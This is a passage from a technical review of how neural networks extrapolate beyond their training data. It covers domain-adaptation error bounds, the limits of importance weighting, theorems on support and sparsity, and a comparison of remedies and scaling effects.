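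These categories describe outputs, not mechanisms, and some outputs fit more than one. The weather model's stalled storms could imitate the deepest tropical storms in its training data or result from a learned rule. Similarly, a clock generator that ignored the requested time would draw 10:10 about as often as its training photographs show it, which would be an image version of the optimal constant solution.

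### Does a network revert to nearby behaviour?

Rocha and colleagues treat continuing the trend and giving an average answer as the same failure, because in both cases the network uses a default in place of the true law. This explains why both outputs are wrong, but it doesn't predict which one the network will produce.

The claim that networks revert to nearby behaviour is more specific. It predicts that the output in a gap will resemble the correct outputs for the closest training inputs. The coins, birds, balls and storms fit this fairly well, but several other results do not:

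- The closest training example to a clock at 2:35 is probably a clock at about 2:35. The generators drew the most common time, not the nearest one.
- The average answer depends on the whole training set, so it can be far from the answers for the closest examples.
- The transformer's curve for a blend of a line and a wave resembled neither family.
- Ten networks trained to draw arrows used the same data, but they drew very different arrows at the missing angles.
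- Some networks simply gave the right answer, including the video generator that swung lamps longer than any in its training data.

The claim is also easy to defend after the fact, because one can find a measure of closeness that fits almost any output. In the video and weather experiments, the researchers inferred what counted as near from the networks' outputs. A proper test requires choosing the measure first. Bonnasse-Gahot's image experiments and the study of omitted chemical elements come closer to such a test, because they compared errors with distances inside the network. Errors generally rose with distance, but both studies needed the trained network to measure that distance.

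More of the evidence fits a weaker claim, that a network usually reuses something it learned elsewhere when the data do not determine the output. It may reuse the nearest answer, the most common one or the simplest rule. But this claim is little help in predicting what a particular network will do, and it still doesn't cover the erratic curves.

### A bound on the error

Learning theory asks when low error on the training distribution guarantees low error on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for classifiers with two possible labels. Let S be the training distribution, T the new one, and H the family of classifiers that the learning method can choose from. With high probability, every classifier h in H satisfies

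error on T ≤ error on S + ½d(S, T) + λ + sampling error

The error on S is the ordinary one. The divergence d measures how differently the two distributions can treat a pair of classifiers:

d(S, T) = 2 × max over h, h′ in H of | P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′) |

Here P_S(h ≠ h′) is the probability that h and h′ give different answers to an input from S. If two classifiers always agree on training inputs but always disagree on new ones, d has its largest possible value, 2. Researchers can estimate d from unlabelled inputs because it does not depend on the correct labels.

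The term λ is the lowest total error that any single classifier in H achieves on the two distributions. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both. Calculating λ requires correct labels from T, which are usually missing.

The sampling error allows for estimating d from m unlabelled inputs from each distribution:

4 √( (2D log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m )

where δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. D is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. With a million inputs and a δ of 5%, this term is about 0.2 if D is 100, but more than 20 if D is a million. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is of little practical use for very flexible networks.

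The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. The error of h on T is at most the error of h* on T plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on T. That rate is at most ½d higher than their disagreement rate on S, which is at most the sum of their errors on S. The errors of h* on S and T add up to λ.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of what the bound leaves open. The training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 everywhere else. The only available classifiers output 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. The best threshold is 0.7, which mislabels only the 10% of training inputs between 0.9 and 1.

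Suppose all the new inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The classifier is then wrong every time, and the bound, ignoring sampling error, is 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.2. If the correct label for the new inputs were 0 instead, the same classifier would always be right, but the bound would be 1.1. Neither bound is informative, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The learning method receives the same labelled training inputs and unlabelled new inputs in both situations.

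Giving more weight to the training inputs between 0.9 and 1 would move the threshold to 1, which would correct every error in the first situation but make every answer wrong in the second.

In the second situation, the labels change between training and use, but the problem can also occur when they don't. The paper proves that even if the correct labels stay the same, neither a small divergence nor a small λ is enough on its own to guarantee success. Its proofs use training and new inputs at alternating points on a fine grid, so no input has two labels. Without labelled examples from the new distribution, a guarantee requires both a small divergence and a small λ, or some further assumption.

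A few labelled examples from T can help. If they receive a share α of the training weight, the weighted error differs from the error on T by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). In the first situation, ½d + λ is 1.1, so with α = 0.9 the difference is at most 0.11. But most of the weight then rests on a few examples, which may be unrepresentative by chance.

### Why reweighting cannot fill a gap

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by

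w(x, y) = p_new(x, y) / p_train(x, y)

so that examples that are more common in use than in training count for more. Suppose that a dog-and-cat network's training photographs are 90% Labradors and 10% cats, but the photographs in use are 30% Labradors, 30% cats and 40% Dalmatians. The weights for Labradors and cats are 1/3 and 3. The weighted training loss is then

0.9 × ⅓ × loss on Labradors + 0.1 × 3 × loss on cats = 0.3 × loss on Labradors + 0.3 × loss on cats

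These are the right proportions for Labradors and cats. But the weight for Dalmatians would be 0.4/0, which is undefined, and there are no Dalmatian photographs to apply it to. The weighted loss therefore leaves out 0.4 × loss on Dalmatians, however badly the network does on them.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove in general that the weighted loss has the same expected value as the loss in use when the training support covers every input that occurs in use. When the support misses some of those inputs, the expected weighted loss is always too low.

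Their solution needs a small set of labelled examples from the new distribution. A separate algorithm outlines the region that the training data occupy and divides the new examples into those inside it and those outside. The method uses the examples inside the region to help set the weights and adds those outside directly to the training set. In one demonstration, the inputs filled four squares, but the training data came from only the two on the left. The method also received one labelled example from each square. Ordinary weighting worked for one arrangement of the labels and failed completely for another, whereas the new method worked for both. Training on the four labelled examples alone gave unsatisfactory results, so the original training data also helped.

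Inside the support, weighting can fail for a different reason. As the bird experiments showed, a large network can fit the rare images and bring even their weighted loss close to zero. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* found that a penalty on large weights or batch normalisation partly restored the effect of weighting, but that dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Developers would then have to control the weighting by adjusting the penalty's strength, which the paper describes as odd. According to *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), the studies that found that weighting loses its effect in networks all used losses with exponential tails, such as cross-entropy, so the result may not apply to every loss.

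### Two rules that agree on the training data

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, prove what full support guarantees and what can happen without it. A two-rule example illustrates both results. The inputs are the positive whole numbers, and the correct rule is one of these:

- u outputs 1 for every number.
- v outputs 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones.

If training uses only odd numbers, u and v are as indistinguishable as the two worlds in Zhao's proof. If half the numbers the network is later used on are even, its error rates under u and v add up to at least 50%, so at least one of them is 25% or more. A single even number in the training set would be enough to tell u and v apart.

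By the out-of-support theorem, this problem can arise for any set of three or more yes-or-no rules on infinitely many inputs. At each input, at least two of any three of the rules must agree, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If the training distribution covers only those inputs, no amount of data can distinguish the pair. The theorem proves only that such a training distribution exists, and some gaps are harmless. If u and v were the only candidates, for example, a gap in the odd numbers would do no damage.

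The full-support theorem guarantees that some learning method succeeds on any new distribution, given enough examples, if every possible input has some chance of appearing in training, the labels contain no errors and the set of candidate rules is finite. Suppose two rules differ only in a region that supplies 1% of the training examples. The chance that n random examples all miss it is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 1% after 459 examples. If the region supplies only 0.001%, this takes about 460,000 examples.

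The maze agents showed that finding the exceptions is not always enough in practice. The learning method in the theorem rejects any rule that contradicts even one label, but training on average reward can leave such a rule in place.

The same paper shows that a guarantee can depend on how the inputs are divided into seen and unseen. For example, if a machine with at most q internal states can compute the correct rule for labelling strings of symbols, the labels of all strings up to length 2q − 2 determine the label of every longer string, according to earlier work that Yang and colleagues cite. With six states, a length of 10 is enough. But this guarantee covers only a division by length. For infinitely many inputs and any set of more than two rules, some other division always needs more examples than any number chosen in advance. Therefore, no measure of nearness can guarantee success for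 every rule and every gap.

### Rules that depend on few features

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a condition under which a rule does carry over to a different distribution. Their example is a network that sorts cats from dogs after training on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. In new photographs, the pixel is yellow. These two rules fit the training data equally well:

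- Identify the animal.
- Identify the animal, but reverse the answer if the pixel is yellow.

The bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues gives no useful guarantee here, even though nobody expects the colour of one pixel to matter. The two rules agree on every training photograph and disagree on every new one, so ½d = 1 if the family H contains both.

Aaronson and colleagues instead favour rules that use few features. Suppose that the input has n features and that the correct rule f uses at most k of them. The learned rule h must also use at most k features and fit all the training examples. Let A be the set of features that f or h uses. If the features in A have the same joint distribution in training and in use, then with high probability h has an error of at most ε in use, however much the other features change. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the number of examples needed grows as

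(D + k log n) / ε

where D is now the VC dimension of the rules on k features. Because n appears only in a logarithm, adding many irrelevant features has little effect.

The set A must include the features used by the learned rule as well as those used by the correct one. When the pixel's distribution changes, the guarantee still covers a network that learned to identify the animal, but not one that learned the reversing rule, because that rule uses the pixel.

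A more general version needs only partial overlap. For every event involving the features in A that has a probability of at least ε in use,

probability in training ≥ r × probability in use

The number of examples needed then grows roughly as 1/r. In the bird photographs, each kind of bird is on the wrong background 5% of the time in training and 50% in the test. If the kind of bird and the background were ready-made features, r would be 5/50 = 0.1, and training would require roughly ten times as many examples as with full overlap. If no training images were mismatched, r would be zero, and the theorem would guarantee nothing for a rule based on the background.

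The theorem does not explain the failure of the actual bird classifiers, because they did not meet its conditions. They received pixels rather than ready-made features, and a network that memorises individual images uses many features at once. The paper extends the result to rules that depend on a few combinations of features, which is closer to what a network's first layer computes, but the number of examples needed can then grow in proportion to n. Neither version proves that gradient descent will find a rule that uses few features. Checking the overlap in advance also requires knowing which features the correct rule uses.

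The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. It requires combinations of features to overlap, as well as the individual features, but the video generator predicted collisions with new pairs of familiar speeds. Success on new combinations needs some further assumption about how the features combine.

The same idea can be applied to the input format, so that extrapolation becomes a problem of new combinations of familiar digits. *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values* (2025) scales each input to lie between 0 and 1 and writes it in binary. The first digit is 0 below one half and 1 above it. If the training inputs all fall below one half, that digit never changes and the network can't learn what it means, so every digit must take both values in training. With ten years of data and a forecast two years ahead, dividing all times by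 twelve years makes the training data reach 0.83, above the recommended minimum of 0.7.

In a small test of sparsity itself, Aaronson and colleagues predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained simple linear classifiers on data from California and tested them on Texas. A penalty controlled how many of 711 input columns each classifier used:

| Columns used | Accuracy, California | Accuracy, Texas |
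|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 536 | 87.7% | 85.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The drop in Texas does not show up in the California figures, which are for people left out of training. Accuracy in Texas fell from 82.9% to 77.3% between 672 and 702 columns, a large drop for only 30 more columns. The number of columns may not be the only cause, because a weaker penalty also allows larger weights. The researchers measured the shift in each column separately, whereas the theorem is about the columns' joint distribution.

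### What each remedy requires

The remedies in the eight cases need different kinds of knowledge:

| Remedy | What it requires | Does someone need to know where the gap is? |
|---|---|---|
| Broader coverage | Correct examples of what is missing, or of its parts in other combinations | Yes, at least which feature needs more variety |
| Reweighting | Some rare examples, usually with group labels | Yes, to identify the rare groups |
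| Seeking out failures | A way to generate exceptions, correct rewards and a good estimate of the best possible score | No, but the generator must be able to vary the right feature |
| Built-in structure | Knowledge of the form of the answer | No, but the structure must match the problem |
| A reference with the input | Part of the answer for each request | No, but the user must know that the request needs one |
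| A cautious default | A loss or reward under which caution is the best constant answer | No |

Broader coverage in the training data is the most direct remedy, and it worked in most of the cases where researchers tried it. The added data doesn't always have to fill the whole gap, since storms from another ocean and blends of other waves also helped. Reweighting needs no new data, but it can't help if the rare group is absent. Searching for high regret doesn't require labeling the rare groups, though so far it has worked mainly in games where a program can create new levels and calculate the best possible score.

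Built-in structure can help a network generalize furthest beyond its training data, but only in the directions the structure covers. Rocha and colleagues make this point about networks with a built-in symmetry. For example, a network designed to treat every rotation of an object alike will handle new angles but may still fail on new sizes. They also propose predicting such failures from a network's design, on the principle that an output is subject only to the limits of the trained components used to calculate it. One part of a system can therefore be exact while another extrapolates badly.

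A network needs varied training data even when its structure is well matched to the task, as Xu and colleagues found with graph networks. According to *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022), the built-in structure does weaken this requirement.

A reference makes a single answer easier but doesn't fill the gap in the training data. A cautious default doesn't fill it either, but it reduces the harm from a wrong answer, provided the network does return to that constant answer. Limiting the output's size is a weaker precaution. Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose camera is exposed to brighter light than in training. Layer normalisation could keep the network from outputting an extreme voltage, but it would not make the movement correct.

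### When scale helped

In the error bound, more unlabelled inputs reduce the sampling error, and more training examples can reduce the error on S. Neither changes the divergence or λ if the new data come from the same two distributions. The experimental results are largely consistent with this, since more data of the same kind did not reliably help with unfamiliar speeds or circle sizes and increased the error for materials with hydrogen.

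More data helped when it brought more variety, such as more training tasks for the small transformers or more pairs of shape and colour for the image generators.

The effect of network size depended on what the network used the extra capacity for. A larger video generator did better on new combinations of objects but no better at unfamiliar speeds. Size seems to have been a disadvantage where the extra capacity made memorising easier, as with the face classifiers and the small transformers.

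Longer training gradually corrected some of the maze agents but strengthened the memorised solution in transformers trained on too few tasks.

Results from large pretrained models are harder to interpret. Pretrained video generators extrapolated the lamp's motion better than small networks trained from scratch, but the two groups differed in both size and earlier training data. The best vision-language models of 2026 also count altered objects far better than those of 2025. The published scores don't separate the effects of larger models, more varied data and better training methods.
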